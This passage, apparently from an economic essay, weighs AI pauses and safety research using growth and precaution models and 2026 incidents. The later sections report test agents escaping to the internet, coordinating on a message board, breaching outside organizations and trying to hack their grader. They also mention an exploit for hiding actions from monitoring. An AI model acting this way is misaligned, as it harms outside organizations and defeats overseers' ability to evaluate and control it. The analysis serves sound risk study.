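Step hazard, the risk created by making each technological advance, also changes the result. If this hazard is proportional to speed, as in Jones's models, going faster doesn't change the total risk from those advances. If doubling the speed more than doubles the hazard, faster growth adds danger unless society responds with enough extra safety spending. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that such a response makes faster growth safer under a wider range of conditions, but they acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the effect. The formula treats every safety measure as if it could cover many experiments at once, as wastewater monitoring can for biological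 experiments, but some measures, such as safety equipment, must be provided separately for each laboratory.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, took this to mean that pausing usually increases danger. But the result doesn't show that about a temporary pause in one technology, especially if researchers use the time to make it safer.

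A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that the case for speed fails if the peak in risk is very high, as it might be with advanced AI. But a high peak of state hazard is by itself a reason to get past it quickly. The objection holds if slowing down gives researchers time to lower the peak.

### How long people alive today should wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch of superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by ending aging. If the choice is between launching now and never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of universal death is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33 percent.

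He then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. The best delay is short when research makes very fast progress, because the risk soon becomes acceptable, and also when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. With his life expectancies and a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is about nine years if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, less than two years if it removes nine-tenths, and zero if it removes only a hundredth.

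In the earlier example of a launch with a 20 percent risk, the best delay falls from 29 years to about eight months if the aim is to save people alive today rather than to preserve humanity's future. Research is equally productive in both cases, but people with 40 years left face an annual death rate of about 2.5 percent while they wait, compared with an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent. Much of the disagreement about delay therefore depends on which aim is chosen. In a forum post about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside the analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk.

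Discounting usually lengthens the best delay in his model, because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the delay instead. Under many assumptions, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

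### A ceiling on danger and a deadline for development

In Bostrom's model, safety progress simply comes with time. In a preprint, Gan instead models an AI lab that divides its compute (chips and data centers) among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months.

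The monthly hazard is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard, for the current model and for all later ones.

A regulator wants to promise that the combined monthly hazard from three companies will not exceed about 4.9 percent, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12-month limit reflects an estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

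The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody knows how productive it is. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, and with all compute going to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes about 17.2 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. If research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

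One policy that works at slightly higher productivity is to put all the lab's compute into safety research for a year and develop AI afterwards. By then the lab's compute has quadrupled, so it can follow the full-speed development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. The table compares several versions of this policy, with productivity as a share of Gan's assumed value.

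| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Catastrophe risk at assumed productivity | Five-year service value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Fails | 75% | 0% |
| 12 months of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| 12 months of learning, then 5% of compute to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% of compute to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

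If productivity is only 0.69, the risk under the policy in the second row is 8 percent. Gan compares this with 75 percent at full speed, but that figure assumes the higher productivity, so the policy's advantage at 0.69 would be even larger. Gan does not establish whether any policy can keep both promises when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

The loss to customers looks small partly because compute grows so quickly that most of the five-year value comes late in the period. The policy that reduces this value by 13 percent gives customers nothing for the first 30 months. Gan also doesn't weight services by the chance that anyone survives to use them.

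All these figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and on assumptions Gan added, rather than on estimates from data. The project supplied the 18-month timetable, the 75 percent risk, the one-year lead, and a guess that strict safety rules would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan treated those rules as a 12-month pause and calculated that safety research would have to cut all later hazard by 8.3 percent a month to produce that result, a rate nobody has measured.

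Gan finds that a lower starting risk does not change the minimum productivity if the ceiling falls in proportion. If the ceiling stays fixed, a less dangerous final model would need less safety knowledge.

In the earlier models, doubt about how well a precaution works usually lowered spending on it. Here doubt raises spending, because the regulator has promised to keep the hazard below the ceiling even at the lowest research productivity it cannot rule out. A rule that fixes how a lab divides its compute avoids that problem because it guarantees only dates, but the risk then depends on how well the research works. If the research has no effect, one such rule that slows development by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

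### Early and late pauses

A short pause lowers total risk if

m × A > w.

Here m is the share of later hazard that a month of research removes, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly state hazard of the current model. At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.12. By month 16 of the full-speed path, the current model is so dangerous and so little development remains that a pause at the usual level of safety research adds risk.

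These figures support an early pause, but safety research may be more useful later, because stronger models may make researchers more productive and knowledge from weak models may become outdated. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause that moves compute from capability to safety research. If research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to start is still the beginning. If half the early knowledge becomes useless but productivity stays the same, the best time is only two months later. With both changes, the best time is about nine months in, and a pause then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8.

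Better research tools alone therefore don't justify Bostrom's advice to pause just before deployment. The advice is strongest if developers can keep a powerful but undeployed system under control, because the hazard of holding it (w) is then low.

An early pause can lower risk in Gan's scenario even if researchers learn nothing. Compute keeps growing during a one-year pause at the start, so the lab later moves through the dangerous levels faster. This cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 4.7 percentage points. This result depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. If rapid catch-up is disproportionately dangerous, the pause could add risk instead.

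### Rivals who share the danger

Gan assumes that the lab follows the rule, but competing developers may have little reason to wait. In *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, Gollier and Treich (2003) argue that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when countries share a global pollution problem. The ten countries that shared an unknown threshold faced the same obstacle to precaution.

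Competition also weakens Trammell and Aschenbrenner's expectation that richer societies will choose safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive dangerous spending no matter how rich people are.

In the race that Tan models, the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10, and the loser gets nothing. Deployment by either carries a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 100. A developer that deploys first expects a payoff of 10 − 20, or −10. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −20. Deploying is better by 10, the value of the prize, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases.

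Raising the loss to 1,000 changes the two payoffs to −190 and −200, but the difference is still 10. Both developers would be better off if neither deployed, yet each deploys if it expects the other to. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which they deploy despite a negative expected payoff. This region grows with the size of the catastrophe because a larger loss makes more deployments unprofitable without stopping them.

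Tan proposes making the deployer liable for the damage or giving the loser a share of the prize. In the example, an equal split would remove the incentive to race. Tan argues that liability would deter unsafe deployment even though nobody could collect damages after extinction, because the same failures can also cause smaller disasters. He does not expect those smaller disasters to stop the race on their own, since the winner would still take the prize.

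### When one developer's restraint lowers the risk

The expected loss is irrelevant to the choice between deploying and waiting only if the risk is the same whichever developer deploys and waiting does not slow the rival. Suppose instead that a rival under less pressure would test its system for longer, which would cut the risk from 20 to 15 percent. Or suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the rival would also wait if the developer waited. The table shows how much a developer gains or loses by deploying instead of waiting.

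| Effect of waiting | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk stays at 20% | +10 | +10 |
| Rival deploys more carefully, at a risk of 15% | +5 | −40 |
| 10% chance that the rival also holds back | +8 | −10 |
| Rival's risk is 20%, the developer's own is 15% | +15 | +60 |

In the second and third rows, the size of the catastrophe matters again. In general, a developer should wait if the reduction in risk multiplied by the developer's own loss from a catastrophe exceeds the prize. If that loss is 100 times the prize, a reduction of just over 1 percentage point is enough. Tan himself links the risk of ruin to the speed of deployment, so it is hard to assume that one developer's restraint would leave the risk unchanged.

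The last row shows the opposite effect. A developer that considers itself safer than its rival has a stronger reason to race when the possible loss is larger. If both developers consider themselves safer, a larger possible loss speeds up the race.

In the original example too, both developers should wait if each is sure the other will, because deploying would bring an expected loss of 10. Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is similarly stable when the loss from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. The two models therefore differ mainly in what rivals expect of each other, and inspections or a credible agreement could change those expectations.

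Better safety techniques may not be enough without such an agreement. Binder points out that selfish actors should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole would, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Under Bostrom's life expectancies, if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a developer who cares only about their own life would launch once the risk fell to about 19 percent. A new technique that cut the risk from 40 to 18 percent would lead them to launch immediately instead of in seven years, with almost the same risk at launch.

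Gan represents the rival only through the deadline and contrasts this with racing models by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) and by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which the rival acts strategically. Even so, Gan's formula shows how much a rival's restraint could help. If an agreement doubled the available delay to 24 months, the minimum productivity of safety research would fall from 57 to 41 percent of the assumed value. If the leader could not delay, the minimum would rise to 96 percent.

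## Whether AI risk meets the formal conditions

The economic models lead to different recommendations for AI largely because they rest on different assumptions about what society can undo, when it learns about a danger, and how harm grows with exposure. In 2026, several AI systems broke into the computers of real organizations during tests. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, then paused or postponed parts of their work. These events provide the first real evidence on some of those assumptions.

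### What developers can and cannot undo

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can stop running it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in new ways during limited internal use. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If developers can withdraw models this easily, irreversibility gives little reason to delay deploying them.

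Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, anyone who has a copy can run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Publication is therefore close to the irreversible step in Arrow and Fisher's economic model.

Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, so releasing a hosted model is reversible only while its security holds. In the earlier release example, releasing a product that the regulator can withdraw is worth 18 and waiting for the study is worth 8. If theft would make withdrawal impossible, release is still better unless the chance of theft is above 83 percent. But if the possible damage is 1,000 instead of 60, waiting is better once the chance of theft exceeds 5 percent. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company recently set up highly restricted computing clusters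 to make its weights harder to steal. The clusters protect the option of withdrawing a model later.

Switching a model off also does not undo what it has already done. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The botnet might keep running after the developer shut down the original agents.

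The withdrawals of 2026 also show that Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption of irreversibility is too strict for hosted models, though it is more realistic for the knowledge of how to build them, which researchers cannot unlearn.

Pauses can have permanent effects too. A developer can restart training and move its staff back, but it may not recover its lead. Amodei says that leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If Chinese developers kept going, a six-week delay across the US industry would use up 12 to 23 percent of the American lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A delay that postponed medical advances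 would also be irreversible for patients who died in the meantime.

Short pauses are among the easier precautions to reverse. Losing a few months' lead is a much smaller permanent loss than losing control of AI, unless the rival that takes the lead is far less careful.

### Whether warnings come before the harm

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had found ways to reach the internet and shared them on an improvised message board. OpenAI says the agents' activity had caused an outage in one of its internal systems by July 4. The next day its security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and blocked a known route that the agents could use to gain more access. It later rebuilt the system, which also cleared the message board, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion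 in mid-July.

OpenAI received a warning more than a week before anyone detected the harm, but treated it as a security fault and carried on. The economic models assume that people understand a signal as soon as it arrives. OpenAI did not recognize what this one implied about the agents, so the warning did not prevent the attack.

The incident also makes it harder to separate lab learning from learning by doing, because the test itself caused the harm. Other developers had similar accidents. KTVU lists a breach by Meta's Muse model during a misconfigured test and three by Google's Gemini in May. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organizations. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a test with fewer users does less harm, but these tests had no ordinary users and still harmed outsiders.

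In Anthropic's review, the failure rate was about 1 in 47,000 runs if each of the three breaches happened in a single run. At that rate, a test with 1,000 similar runs would have had only a 2 percent chance of including a breach. Finding rare failures may therefore require a lot of exposure, even inside a laboratory.

OpenAI's limited internal use of its long-task model revealed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company used those failures to build new tests. This supports Gans's argument for learning by doing, and the exposure was small enough that OpenAI could withdraw the model afterwards. Ordinary testing has also found problems. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research discovered an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*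 (2026).

A test is less useful if the system being tested can influence the result. Amodei notes that the agents in the July incident tried to hack the grader evaluating them. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a clean result cut the chance of harm from 10 to 2.7 percent. If harmful systems can avoid half of the flags, a clean result cuts it only to 7.7 percent. The decision-maker with logarithmic utility accepts at most 5.6 percent, so they would refuse whatever the test showed, and the test would be worthless to them.

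How much researchers can learn also depends on how advanced the models are. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because 2023 models could not deceive people or act coherently as agents, whereas current ones are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, some past scaling was necessary for learning, but researchers can now learn a great deal from existing models without building stronger ones. His argument also suits a company that built those models, and a developer could reuse it to justify building the next one.

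Information can also arrive slowly. Google disclosed Gemini's May breaches in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. A four-month delay in disclosing the next important warning would use up a third to two-thirds of the 6 to 12 months that Amodei mentions. The 2026 incidents show that limited harms can come before catastrophic ones, but some routes to catastrophe may produce no such warning.

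### Total use, capability and thresholds

Most of the 2026 incidents do not fit the toxic-good model, in which danger builds up with use. They were separate breaches, and an AI's hack of one organization last year does not increase the danger to another that repairs its systems. Some other harms, such as dependence on AI, may build up gradually, but they did not lead to the pauses.

Total use still matters, because more activity creates more opportunities for an accident. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It also found that long-running models have more chances to take unwanted actions because they are persistent. This risk resembles a state hazard, except that it accrues with each hour of agent work rather than each month the model exists.

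That difference could weaken the case for a pause that stops only capability research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that state hazard depends on capability. If the hazard depended instead on hours of agent work, and those hours grew in proportion to computing power, the monthly hazard would quadruple in a year even if developers released no stronger models.

The danger probably also rises with capability. OpenAI says the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Amodei believes a swarm that was more capable than the one in July, but no more misaligned, could have caused catastrophic damage. Both are developers' judgments, and nobody has measured how quickly the danger rises.

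It is harder to tell whether the danger comes from having a capable model (a state hazard) or from creating one (a step hazard). OpenAI's long-task model was new and more persistent, so its failures fit either explanation. Developers could begin to separate the two by tracking accidents per hour of use after they introduce each model. A rate that fell quickly would suggest a step hazard, while a steady rate would suggest a state hazard.

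There is no direct evidence of a catastrophic threshold. The thresholds that developers describe are lines people chose, and nothing in the world has to change abruptly when a model crosses one. This applies to the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's safety rules, which its models reached, and to the limits on superintelligence that OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes.

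The most plausible real threshold is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei says this is starting to happen and has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. It could continue gradually, which would fit a hazard-rate model, or run out of control at some unknown point. The absence of a catastrophe so far would prove today's level of AI safe only if harm followed immediately. Some breaches came to light only after months, which suggests that Liski and Salanié's model, in which people may have triggered a harm without knowing it, is more realistic.

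### How far expert estimates differ

Growiec and Prettner report public estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that range from below 0.01 percent to above 95 percent. The median in the survey that Jones cites was 5 or 10 percent.

These figures do not all measure the same thing. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent, for example, assumes development at full speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a fixed probability because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He thinks the right choices could make it very small. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore give different numbers because they expect different policies.

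The survey evidence in the legal argument for precaution has a similar problem. Druzin and colleagues say the researchers who thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war put the chance of a species-ending one at 10 percent or more. But their footnote for this figure also cites a separate survey, and agreeing that AI could cause a catastrophe does not imply any particular probability. They also say most experts who warn about extinction claim only that the risk is unclear, not that extinction is likely.

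We can't tell from these numbers whether opinion has narrowed, because the surveys predate the 2026 incidents and the public estimates come from people who chose to give one. New evidence may not bring experts closer together. Suppose two experts both put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent. One thinks an incident like the July attack is four times as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it isn't, while the other thinks it is equally likely either way. After the incident, the first expert's estimate rises to 31 percent and the second's stays at 10. This kind of disagreement is realistic, since Amodei acknowledges that the attack is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt.

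The wide range is a reason to consider ambiguity, but expected learning matters only if decision-makers might change their estimates. Amodei did change his views, writing in September that he had become convinced over the previous few months that developers needed to slow down.

### Why no single γ gives both results

Two results about relative risk aversion (γ) seem to conflict. In the toxic-good model, expected learning justifies early restraint only if γ is below 1. When γ is constant, this corresponds to the condition that absolute prudence is at least twice absolute risk aversion. In Jones's models, planners are most reluctant to risk extinction for faster growth when γ is above 1.

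The toxic-good result describes how expecting a study changes what a society does. It does not measure how careful the society was to begin with. Jones's result instead concerns how much danger a society accepts for a given gain when nobody expects to learn anything.

The first two columns of results in the table come from the earlier examples. The last two show whether the planner immediately adopts the AI whose extinction risk is equally likely to be zero or 8 percent, first with no study coming and then with a study that will reveal the true risk in ten years.

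| γ | Toxic good used now, without and with a signal | Highest extinction risk accepted for 10% growth | Adopts now, no study | Adopts now, study coming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 and 2.3 | Any below 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 5.6 and 5.6 | 36% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2.9 and 4.0 | 4.9% | Yes | No |

An advocate of precaution cannot argue both that society should hold back while it learns about an accumulating harm and that it should refuse to gamble on growth, because the two arguments depend on different values of γ. With a γ of 0.5, society would hold back while it learns, but it would also accept almost any extinction risk. With a γ of 2, it would refuse the gamble, but it would use more of the toxic good when it expected to learn.

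However, the planner with a γ of 2 waits for the study of extinction risk, because adoption is irreversible. The planners with a γ of 0.5 or 1 would accept the AI even at an 8 percent risk of extinction, so the study would not change their decision. A planner with a γ of 3 would reject the AI at the average risk of 4 percent, and would use the study only to decide whether to adopt later.

The condition on P and A therefore matters less for extinction than for survivable harms that build up with use, and few of the 2026 incidents were of that kind. If γ is above 1 for most people, as Gollier believed, the precautionary effect would not justify early restraint, but irreversibility still could.

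Separating attitudes to risk from attitudes to time does not clearly remove the tension. In the toxic-good model, the attitude to time determines the direction of the effect. In Jones's model, consumption is certain as long as humanity survives, so γ largely reflects how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer over time. A high willingness to shift consumption between periods might therefore restore the precautionary effect but also make growth more attractive.

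### What the 2026 pauses cost and achieved

OpenAI announced its first pause in August. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, on the latest models it meant to deploy. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller experiments produced more evidence about the models' behavior and the safeguards. Of all the 2026 measures, this hold comes closest to what economists mean by early restraint, because OpenAI postponed a large step while it learned from smaller ones.

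OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in improving its safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but gave no total. Experts estimated that the computing needed to investigate the July attack had cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding the pause. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports a continuing 20 percent increase in computing overhead during development. In Gan's model, where quadrupling the computing used for research doubles the speed of research, a 20 percent overhead would slow capability research by about 9 percent, which over a year is roughly equivalent to a one-month pause.

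In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed on October 1. The exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, so people outside the company benefited too. METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in their own review but have not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

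Anthropic's delay was different because no incident had prompted it, according to Amodei. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and Amodei says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei described the delays as costly. The main purpose is to gain time to make AI safer, as in Binder's and Gan's models.

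These pauses only partly reduced exposure. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research, which offsets some of the delay. Anthropic also released updated versions of two of its most advanced models in November. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check when the security work is finished, though it believes Anthropic did move the date.

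The stock market does not show the cost either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October 26 filing, and index funds had to buy the stock on the day of the announcement for unrelated reasons.

The cost of a pause may matter less than its effect on risk. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, a pause that cost the United States $1 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 3.4 million. But the companies report repairs and staff transfers rather than changes in risk. The 18,000 fixes do not show how many flaws remain or whether any of them could have led to a catastrophe.

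Under Gan's condition, whether a pause is useful depends heavily on the size of the danger ahead. At the start of his scenario, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a month's pause lowers total risk if research removes more than about 0.14 percent of the later hazard, a sixtieth of the rate he assumes. If the chance of catastrophe were 5 percent and the current AI model were as dangerous as in his scenario, research would have to remove almost 4 percent of the later hazard. Experts who disagree about the overall risk can therefore also disagree about whether the same pause helps.

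Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest another reason to slow down early. In an extension of their model, a dangerous technology can become safe over time, but more slowly at higher levels of the technology. If that is true of AI, researchers will get more protection from a month spent at today's level than from a month at a later one. The pauses have not lasted long enough to test this.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The July warning at OpenAI came close enough to the attack that a two-week wait might have left time to act on it, if staff had understood it. But even a 90-day wait would have ended before the public learned about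 Gemini's breaches.

It is also unclear whether one company's restraint makes others more careful. Amodei says rivals become more interested in a safety practice when job candidates who chose Anthropic tell them the practice was the reason. This is some evidence against Tan's assumption that restraint changes nothing, but it comes from Anthropic itself. OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents, so they do not show that it was responding to Anthropic.

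### The conditions compared

The confidence ratings in the table refer to the verdicts, and "low" means that new evidence could easily change them.

| Condition | Evidence | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society cannot undo exposure | Developers withdrew or held back hosted models, but cannot recall published or stolen weights | Met for weights, only partly for hosted models | High |
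| Society can undo the precaution | Training resumed within weeks, but a lost lead may be permanent | Mostly met for short pauses | Medium |
| Knowledge arrives before harm | OpenAI had a warning before the July attack but misread it, and reviews found other flaws in time | Partly met for limited harms, unknown for catastrophe | Low |
| Learning does not require exposure | Internal use revealed failures that tests had missed, and tests themselves caused breaches | Only partly met | Medium |
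| Harm builds up in proportion to total use | The breaches were mostly separate events | Mostly not met | Medium |
| The hazard rises with capability | OpenAI and Amodei both say so, but nobody has measured it | Probably met | Medium |
| A catastrophic threshold exists | Developers have set thresholds for their own rules, and self-improvement may contain a real one | Unknown | Low |
| The probabilities are in doubt | Estimates range from below 0.01 to above 95 percent | Met | High |
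| P is at least 2A | Most estimates put γ above 1, but there is little direct evidence on prudence | Probably not met | Low |
| Growth cannot compensate for a high extinction risk | Follows in Jones's models if γ is clearly above 1 | Probably met | Medium |
| Pauses and safety work reduce the risk | Developers fixed many flaws, but nobody has measured the change in risk | Plausible | Low |
| One developer's restraint lowers the total risk | Amodei reports that rivals copy safety practices, but they may also catch up | Unknown | Low |
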